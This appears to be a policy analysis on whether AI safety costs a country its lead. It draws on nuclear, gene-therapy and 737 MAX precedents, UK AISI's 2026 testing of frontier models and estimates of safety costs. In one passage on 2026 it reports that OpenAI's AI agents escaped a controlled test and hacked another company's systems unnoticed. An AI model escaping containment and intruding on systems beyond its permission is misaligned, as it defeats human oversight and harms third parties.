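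Competition makes this harder to solve. In a formal model described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, each additional company in a race for AGI leads the others to devote a larger share of their resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. All of them might prefer a slower race, but none can easily slow down alone. The economist Kenneth Rogoff sees the same problem between governments, writing in Advisor Perspectives' *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2026) that neither the United States nor China is willing to slow down despite an uncomfortably high risk of catastrophic failure.

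The case for preventing such a catastrophe holds even without an argument about leadership. The economist Charles Jones calculates how much to spend by putting a value on the lives at risk, as governments do when they assess safety rules. He concludes that even a 1% risk would justify large spending (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). At $10 million per life, a typical figure in American regulation, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. A country could accept this reasoning even if it cared only about its own citizens. But the spending has to reduce the risk, and in the example above, no amount of domestic spending on safer models would remove the other country's 2%.

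Some domestic spending does help protect a country from failures abroad. Jackson gives the example of a disease outbreak started with the help of AI. Preventing such an outbreak requires caution from everyone who could start one, but a country that detects it early and keeps its hospitals running will suffer less, wherever it began. Unless the catastrophe is total, this kind of preparation can affect which country recovers first. Prevention depends more on cooperation, and Egan and colleagues recommend working even with adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

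## Have accidents cost countries their lead in other technologies?

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for the claim that a country can lose its lead because of one accident. Matheny used it in his warning to Congress, and Just Security's essay took Chernobyl as its model. The United States was also ahead, or level with its main rival, when things went badly wrong in gene therapy and with the Boeing 737 MAX. Leadership is relative, so the question in each case is whether the country at fault fell behind others. All three cases are famous because people reacted strongly to them, so their effects were probably larger than those of an average accident.

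### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The control panel didn't show that the valve was open, so the operators noticed too late. Little radiation got out, and researchers have found no effect on health. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, as the table shows, so the accident alone doesn't explain why they ordered none for decades afterwards. The table's figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

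| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 129 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–85 | 0 | 62 | 96 |
| 1986–90 | 0 | 6 | 112 |

The decline followed the 1973 oil crisis. Growth in American energy use fell from 7% a year to 1% or 2%, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. In 1974 utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected to need less power (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

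Poberejsky and Gex (2024) put much more of the blame on Three Mile Island in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They point out that utilities abandoned 32 half-built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. They also combined data from other countries into an artificial "United States" that resembled the real one until 1979, then compared the two. From this comparison, they estimated that the country would have had about 200 more reactors without the accident.

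That number is probably far too high. The method counts every difference between America and other countries after 1979 as an effect of the accident, including the loss of orders that utilities had already stopped placing. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977 and 2013 mainly to cheap gas and earlier building delays. Most likely, high costs and weak demand ended the boom, while the accident led to the cancellation of some half-built plants and made a revival harder.

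### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986, in Soviet Ukraine, was much worse than Three Mile Island. A reactor exploded during a badly planned test and spread radioactive material over large parts of Europe. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) compares the effects of the two accidents using data on reactor construction starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. The analysis allows for each country's energy use and its construction starts the year before.

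Three Mile Island had no significant effect worldwide, though her model shows a long-lasting one in the United States. Chernobyl had a clear worldwide effect. She estimates that countries started only 44% of the capacity they would otherwise have started (−0.82 on a natural-log scale), or 58% after allowing for the general downward trend (−0.54).

These percentages are rough. Csereklyei tried 30,504 combinations of how long each accident mattered in each country and kept the one that fitted best, which makes it easier to find an effect. Some results are also odd, such as Chernobyl's apparent negative effect on nuclear power in France until 2009. Nuclear plants already supplied about two-thirds of French electricity by the mid-1980s, so the country had little need for more.

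Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, studied 34 countries and found that after Chernobyl the average democracy added about one fewer reactor a year than before, compared with 0.3 fewer in other countries, after allowing for each country's own trend. They think fossil-fuel interests used the public's fear against nuclear power. In the US Congress, donations from fossil-fuel companies were associated with votes against nuclear power after the accident but not before it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often.

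Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes the economists' estimate that the world has 389 fewer nuclear plants because of Chernobyl. This total is less convincing than the political evidence, because it assumes that the earlier growth would have continued. In the United States it could not have. By 1978, utilities there had already ordered the reactors that would open in the 1980s, and the fleet stopped growing after 1990 because there were none left to finish.

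### Who builds reactors now?

Russia's experience suggests that accidents don't necessarily shift leadership to countries that avoided them. Chernobyl did set Russia back, since by Csereklyei's account it waited twenty years before starting a new plant, although the collapse of the Soviet economy would have stopped much of the building anyway. But pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reported that by mid-2025 the Russian state company Rosatom was again among the largest reactor builders in the world, and that nobody was building a reactor anywhere in the Americas.

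Chinese or Russian designs account for 94% of the reactors that countries began to build in the past decade, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026*. China has 64 operable reactors and 37 more under construction (IntelliNews, *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*). Csereklyei found that Chernobyl's negative effect on reactor construction had worn off in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005. She found no such effect in Japan.

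The United States lost its lead in building reactors, but costs explain this at least as well as accidents do. Makarin and colleagues report that a recent Chinese reactor took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion. The estimate for two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion. Safety rules adopted after the accidents account for some of the cost difference between the countries, so the two explanations overlap.

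The countries that gave up nuclear power often did so after accidents in other countries. Italy closed its plants after Chernobyl. Germany has closed all of its reactors since the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, while Japan has been restarting some of its own.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a gene, usually carried by a modified virus. The first trials took place in the United States in 1989 and 1990, according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*. On 17 September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager with a rare liver disorder, died four days after receiving such a virus in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. His immune system had reacted violently and his organs had failed.

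A lawsuit, a government investigation and new rules followed Gelsinger's death, and American gene therapy trials stopped for a time (Haseltine, in *Gene Therapy, DNA's Past, RNA's Future*). The halt was only partial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the trials at Gelsinger's institute, but WHYY's *In clinical trials, the fate of Jesse Gelsinger echoes still* notes that other trials continued. The usual estimate of the delay to the field is a decade (Live Science, *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*).

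Later failures also contributed to that delay. In 2002 and 2003 two children in a trial for an inherited immune deficiency developed leukaemia, and researchers later halted a promising haemophilia trial, as The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* recounts. James Wilson, who led the trial in which Gelsinger died, called the death a "precipitating event" but thought the field was heading for trouble anyway (Scientific American's *Tribulations of a Trial*). Wilson had an obvious interest in that view, but the later failures support it. The viruses used in the 1990s were not safe enough, and someone would have discovered this sooner or later.

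The United States lost time, but it is hard to find a country that overtook it. Three years after the American crisis, a leading European programme had its own, with the leukaemia cases in France. China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, the European Union approved one for a rare blood-fat disorder in 2012, and the United States approved its first only in 2017. But the Chinese product never won approval in the West, and the European one had almost no buyers and left the market. Well over half of the world's gene therapy trials up to 2017 took place in the United States.

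Wilson's laboratory also helped the field recover. It found 120 new viruses that seemed likely to carry genes more safely and sent them to 700 researchers around the world. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia, the city where Gelsinger died, treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy designed for his particular mutation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft provide the best evidence that an accident can shift leadership. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide, and Boeing's deliveries in the second quarter of 2019 were 54% lower than a year earlier (Los Angeles Times' *Boeing's jet deliveries slide as 737 Max grounding takes a toll* (2019)).

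The yearly totals come from FreightWaves' *Boeing's 2019 drop in commercial airplane deliveries a stark reversal from 2018*.

| | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | 806 | 380 | −426 |
| Airbus | 800 | 863 | +63 |

Europe's Airbus took the lead, mostly because Boeing's deliveries fell. Airbus delivered only 63 more planes than the year before, while Boeing delivered 426 fewer. Part of Airbus's increase came from the A220, which it had acquired in mid-2018. Airbus couldn't supply new customers for four years, according to The Conversation's *Airbus again becomes the world's leading aircraft manufacturer*. The analyst Richard Aboulafia called Airbus "a winner only at the margins", Malay Mail (2019) reported.

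Airbus might have overtaken Boeing anyway. Trefis' *How Airbus Has Grown Over The Years To Dethrone Boeing* (2020) argues from the two companies' earlier results that Airbus was already on course to do so. But normal growth could not have opened a gap of 483 planes in one year.

The damage to Boeing lasted for years, though the pandemic and later manufacturing faults added to it. In the first quarter of 2026, Boeing delivered more planes than Airbus, 143 to 114 (Stickney, *Boeing Reclaims Delivery Lead Over Airbus in Q1 2026*). That doesn't mean Boeing has fully recovered, because a shortage of engines was limiting Airbus's deliveries and Airbus still won 398 net orders to Boeing's 149 (Aviantics Labs, *Boeing Out-Delivers Airbus for the First Time Since the MAX Crisis*).

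The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lost standing too. Other authorities had generally relied on its judgement of American planes. After the second crash, the FAA at first said the MAX was safe to fly. China grounded the plane on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The FAA cleared it in November 2020, but European regulators completed their own review before clearing it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, though the trade dispute with the United States may have contributed to that delay. Europe still accepts much of the FAA's work, but the FAA's loss of standing weakened American influence over the rules as well as American sales.

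### What makes a rival gain

All three accidents were costly, but only the MAX crashes clearly moved business to a foreign competitor. Airlines still needed planes and blamed Boeing for the fault, so they still considered the Airbus A320 acceptable. A utility that gave up on an American reactor usually burned coal or gas instead of buying a foreign reactor. Gene therapy had hardly any business for a competitor to take, and the French programme used viruses that had their own dangers. An accident therefore seems to shift leadership when customers think a foreign product is safer and the foreign company can deliver enough of it.

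AI meets the second condition more easily than aircraft do. Airbus needed years to build more planes, whereas a company that loses confidence in one AI model can often switch to another within days or weeks, as long as the new supplier has enough computing power. But the new supplier may also be American. A customer who leaves OpenAI and still wants the best available model will probably choose Anthropic or Google, in which case the United States would lose nothing. For routine work, though, the replacement could well be a cheap Chinese model.

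The public may also blame one company rather than AI as a whole, as it did with Boeing. This is less certain, because developers train their models in similar ways, so many models could share the same fault. Switching suppliers would not help then, and the public might react more as it did after Chernobyl.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. New American reactors kept opening for more than a decade after the last order, so the country could stop ordering them for years without producing less nuclear power. A similar pause in AI would hurt a country within months if its rivals continued, though a short pause is also easier to make up.

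### A first test in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company noticing at first. There is limited evidence of how the public reacted. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points, so the rise may not be real.

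Other news could also explain a rise. By September AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger to humanity. American opinion had also turned against AI well before the summer. Alberto's *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* collects many poll results, including a Gallup poll published in May in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to more than half, according to Pew figures in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

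Distrust extends beyond the company that had the accident. The same article cites a survey in which about 70% of young Americans distrusted the heads of OpenAI and Meta, and even more distrusted the head of Anthropic. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies. Customers who dislike AI companies in general have little reason to prefer a foreign one.

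In the September poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. When asked to choose, 73% preferred developing AI safely and 23% preferred staying ahead of the rest of the world. Another September poll found that Americans want development slowed but not stopped (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). These answers suggest that voters would accept somewhat slower development, but they don't show whether anyone used AI less or changed supplier.

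The incidents have not visibly weakened the American position so far. On the Arena leaderboard, the American lead over the best Chinese model was about the same on 22 November as in March. But a few months is a short time, and a leaderboard may be slow to show harm, just as the American reactor fleet kept growing for twelve years after the last order.

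## Does the ability to test dangerous AI give a country influence?

The fifth premise is that skill in managing extreme risks is itself an advantage. Britain is a good test of this premise. Its only leading AI developer, DeepMind, belongs to Google, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. In April 2026, the institute got early access to one of the most sensitive American models, but in September it was refused access to a later version.

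### The Mythos test of April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company didn't offer it to the public. About 50 organizations received it through Project Glasswing. Sceptics wondered how much of the alarm was marketing. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" but also thought the people who were panicking were right.

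AISI could check for itself, and it published its results within a week. One test was a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. But the network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected system.

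Most European governments had to rely on Anthropic's own description of its Mythos model. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to the company about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not been able to test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment.

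### Why London and not Brussels?

The number of staff doesn't explain the difference, because the EU's AI Office is large too. But only part of that office works on safety, whereas AISI had more than 100 technical staff. The Decoder reports £100 million in public funding for the British institute, probably a total for several years, but no comparable figure for the EU's safety unit.

Pay rules probably mattered more. AISI can pay more than standard government rates, and it has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office had rigid pay scales and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs. In autumn 2025 it still had important leadership posts to fill.

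These hires also gave AISI links with the companies. By April it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. A company that lends a dangerous model wants testers who will find something useful and keep the model secure, and AISI had a record of doing both. Its network test was also ready to use.

Britain may have received Mythos because of its alliance with Washington rather than its ability to test the model. Britain belongs to Five Eyes, while Germany, which got talks but no model, does not. Canada would be a better comparison because it is also in Five Eyes but has a smaller institute. That comparison is hard to make, though, because Anthropic didn't name about 40 of the organizations that received Mythos.

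Language is a weaker explanation, because ENISA works mostly in English. Fear of EU regulation doesn't fit the facts well either, because Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and OpenAI shared its models with ENISA sooner than Anthropic did. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models by September.

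EU law may also have mattered. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was left out because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the European market, where binding obligations would have applied. On her account, the law was weakest for models considered too dangerous to sell.

Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides argued for months about the type and scope of that access, and the American export restrictions of June complicated the talks (Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). Skilled staff and existing relationships best explain Britain's speed in April, though a single comparison can't rule out the alliance as a cause.

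### The refusal of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In a letter quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI explained that Anthropic had not given the model to any organization outside the United States.

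However, the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as a government spokesperson pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the older Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to Gouin-Peyrot's (2026) *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* ("The European cybersecurity agency tests the 'dangerous' Claude Mythos 5").

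| Model | AISI (United Kingdom) | ENISA (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Published results within a week | No confirmed access |
| Mythos 5, June | Access before release | Access by 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested before release | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |

The British column's entry for Mythos 5 relies on a minister's statement to the House of Lords in June that AISI had both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

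Later that month the White House asked OpenAI as well as Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report summarized in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official explained that the government wanted to secure its own systems first and that the developers were American companies. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

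The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI could presumably use a public model like any other customer. It stood to lose access to models before launch, when a developer can still fix a fault easily, and to special versions, such as those without safeguards.

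Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He credited talks with American officials and companies, including a meeting hosted by King Charles. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Diplomacy seems to have ended the dispute, which suggests that the alliance mattered more in October than it may have in April. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

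The arrangement has held so far, at least for Google and OpenAI. Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as one of the models under test, and OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's November release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that Narayan didn't list every model under test, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1.

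### What Washington can demand

The American counterpart of AISI has a much smaller budget, but the leading developers are in the United States, so the American government can decide that its officials see a model first.

The US government began to use this position in April. The National Security Agency had access to Mythos, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organizations to 120. It worried that the model might be misused and that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service for federal users. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

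Much of this power is informal. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to American reviews before release, and the September hold was formally a request. But in June the government had used an order to shut down two of Anthropic's models, so companies had good reason to treat a later request as more than a suggestion.

Britain was better than the United States at testing models, but it did not get earlier access to them in September because authority over the developers counted for more than testing skill.

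### Can Britain rely on voluntary access?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects Britain's position to get worse. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He says the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

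The October agreement shows that access can be restored, but it doesn't refute McBride's argument, because Washington could withdraw access again. His argument is strongest for models with military or intelligence value and weaker for ordinary commercial models, which American companies want foreign customers to trust.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than about British influence. He called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, Americans also lose when AISI can't test a model, because it may find faults that their own testers miss.

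The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech for the lost access. But the American official gave a different reason, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra while the same speech rules applied.

### The case for mandatory testing

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thinks an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation lacks enforcement power, and he wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists three things that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when public testers and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

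The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would let a new regulator demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit the release of a model, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator would be separate from AISI. This could help the institute keep its good relations with developers, who may be more open with a research partner than with an inspector. But developers would also know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator.

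The EU already has some of these powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers who refuse. The UK government has no such right. But a right of access is of little use without people who can run the tests, and it generally covers only models offered in the EU.

A British law would have the same limitation. A developer that wanted British customers would have to submit its model, but one that sold only to American organizations could ignore the law. If Washington forbade an American company to share a model and London required it to, the company would probably obey Washington and leave the British market. The committee itself notes that most developers of advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Mandatory testing would therefore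 have helped with Opus 5.5 but probably not with Mythos 5.1.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other. This addresses the September problem more directly, because the American government had asked for the hold. But such a guarantee would be only as reliable as the administration that gave it.

### What Britain gained from testing

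The clearest benefit is early warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in just over five hours. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the models ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

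Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had the test results before a speech on AI on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* ("OpenAI's new AI model [beat] England's most advanced cyber test").

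Warnings about what AI can do don't protect computers whose weaknesses haven't been fixed. In late November an attack that used AI tools forced Britain's welfare ministry to take services offline for days, although AISI had been publishing evidence of such abilities since the spring. Britain has become faster at fixing known weaknesses in some places. Narayan reported in October that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time taken from 50 days to eight.

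Testing can also improve the models' safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Narayan said in 2025 that AISI worked with developers to fix weaknesses before models were widely used (CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*). The effect of a particular test is harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protection against cyber misuse after AISI had tested it, but might have added that protection anyway.

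The institute also gives Britain influence over standards. Institutes in several other countries and independent testers in the United States use Inspect, AISI's free software for evaluating models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the industry standard, and that AISI can act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Losing early access to models would weaken this influence less than it would weaken the influence that comes from pre-release testing.

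Burnham wants to use AISI's expertise when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries (Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026)). AISI warned him in a letter that current safety methods have significant limitations, and he cited this warning when he called for an agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Britain can draft standards and persuade other countries to discuss them, but it can't make the United States, which has the best models, accept them.

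The economic gains are more speculative. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year from British firms and organizations that check AI systems. They also cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030. The jobs figure comes from a government report of November 2024, about a year after AISI began, so the institute can't have created most of those jobs. The 2030 estimate depends on very fast growth and the right government policies.

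None of this gave Britain control over the supply of models. AISI's skill made developers more willing to share their models, but it couldn't force them to share one that they or their government wanted to withhold.

### China's seat at the table

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the AI summit in Paris and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association's work abroad included talks with other countries' institutes.

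As of June 2025, the association didn't test models itself, but some of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They tested for political content that the government considers harmful and for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of this work was sometimes unclear.

The network structure let Beijing present a unified position without choosing a single institution to lead or imposing new requirements on Chinese developers. It also raised the standing of experts who worry about catastrophic risks, such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, but they see signs that these experts may also be influencing China's leaders.

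Chinese experts attended the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, before the association existed. Other countries had a reason to invite them because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models. The association gave foreign institutes a useful counterpart, but it probably added less to China's influence than the models did. Britain has few models of its own to bargain with, so its influence depends much more on the quality of its testing.

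## Does caution cost a country its place?

The United States is probably less than a year ahead of China in AI, and a cautious country could lose a lead that small while its rival kept developing the technology. The risk depends on the kind of caution. A few weeks of testing before a launch would hardly affect which country is ahead, whereas a ban on new models until someone has proved them safe could last for decades.

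### The price of ordinary safety work

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of routine safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025). He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to run similar tests, because it would have to pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and extra staff would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% instead. Later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

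To compare this with a lead, one has to turn money into time. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth roughly 3.25 months. If safety work leaves a share k of the computing power for making models more capable, then

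months lost = 3.25 × log₂(1/k)

| Computing power given up | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 days |
| 2% | 3 days |
| 10% | 15 days |
| One-third | 1.9 months |
| One-half | 3.3 months |

If Alexander's estimate of 1% to 2% is right, the United States would therefore lose one to three days. Even if his estimate were five times too low, it would lose only about two weeks.

Rohit Krishnan thinks the formula is wrong to treat safety work only as an expense. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (Strange Loop Canon), he points out that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but slows the company by much more than 2.5%. Engineers who have to coordinate with evaluators try fewer ideas. Krishnan also suspects that compliance work deters the brilliant young researchers the labs want to hire, and that rules only get tighter, as they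 did in finance after 2008.

He is probably right that friction costs more than salaries, since Alexander's own contacts said much the same. But he doesn't measure the friction, and he grants that Facebook must think its lawyers are worth the trouble.

Anthropic offers one of the few real cases. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that withholding Mythos from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. That is far more than three days. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so the company could lose its lead without the country losing anything. Anthropic's experience contradicts Krishnan on recruitment. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier,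 Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of its responsible practices, though he has a strong interest in saying so.

Some safety rules might even help a country stay ahead. Alexander mentions rules that make companies protect their models from theft, which would also keep out Chinese spies, and chip tracking, which would make smuggling harder. Krishnan answers that companies already guard models worth billions. Both men support export controls on chips, which matter far more than testing. Alexander cites figures suggesting that unrestricted chip sales could cut the American advantage in new computing power from about 30 times to 1.7 times. If the advantage in total computing power fell from 16 times to 1.7 times, the loss would be about 10.5 months by the formula above.

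### A third of the research budget

Some scientists want much more than tests. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. According to Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, the paper covers social harms and malicious use as well as loss of control over AI, so not all of that third would go to extreme risks.

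The actual share is almost certainly far lower, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. The closest substitute is the share of AI publications that are about safety, which is only 1% to 3% according to Camara Escudero's summary of the same paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. That figure dates from 2024, and the share of papers may differ a lot from the share of money, especially since companies publish less than they used to. Pledges are a poor guide too. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to the control of superintelligent AI, but *Fortune* reported a year later that the team responsible had never received it.

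Giving up a third of all computing power would shorten the United States' lead by about two months, according to the formula. The loss could be smaller, because research that makes models reliable also makes them more useful. It could be larger if the lost experiments would have led to better methods, because such losses build up over the years.

### Two versions of precaution

All of this work can continue while companies build and sell models. Precaution in the strict sense means holding something back. Lawyers and philosophers distinguish weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle.

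The weak precautionary principle is that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments adopted it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage because full scientific certainty is lacking. Hardly anyone objects to this, partly because it leaves open how much to spend and what to stop. The strong principle requires developers to show that an activity is safe before they go ahead, which moves the burden of proof from critics to developers.

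The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. AI that finds software flaws is an example. If a company releases the AI, criminals may use it to break into banks. If the company withholds it, a criminal with another tool may find the banks' flaws before the banks do. Neither choice is provably safe, so a government that applied the principle consistently could not allow either. Sunstein thinks people escape this contradiction in practice by noticing only some of the dangers, usually the new and vivid ones.

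The usual reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes. Sunstein himself accepts a version of this for the worst outcomes when nobody can estimate their probability. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds the condition that people have relatively little to lose by forgoing the benefits. Getting better chatbots a few months later would easily meet that condition, but delaying a cure for cancer by twenty years would not.

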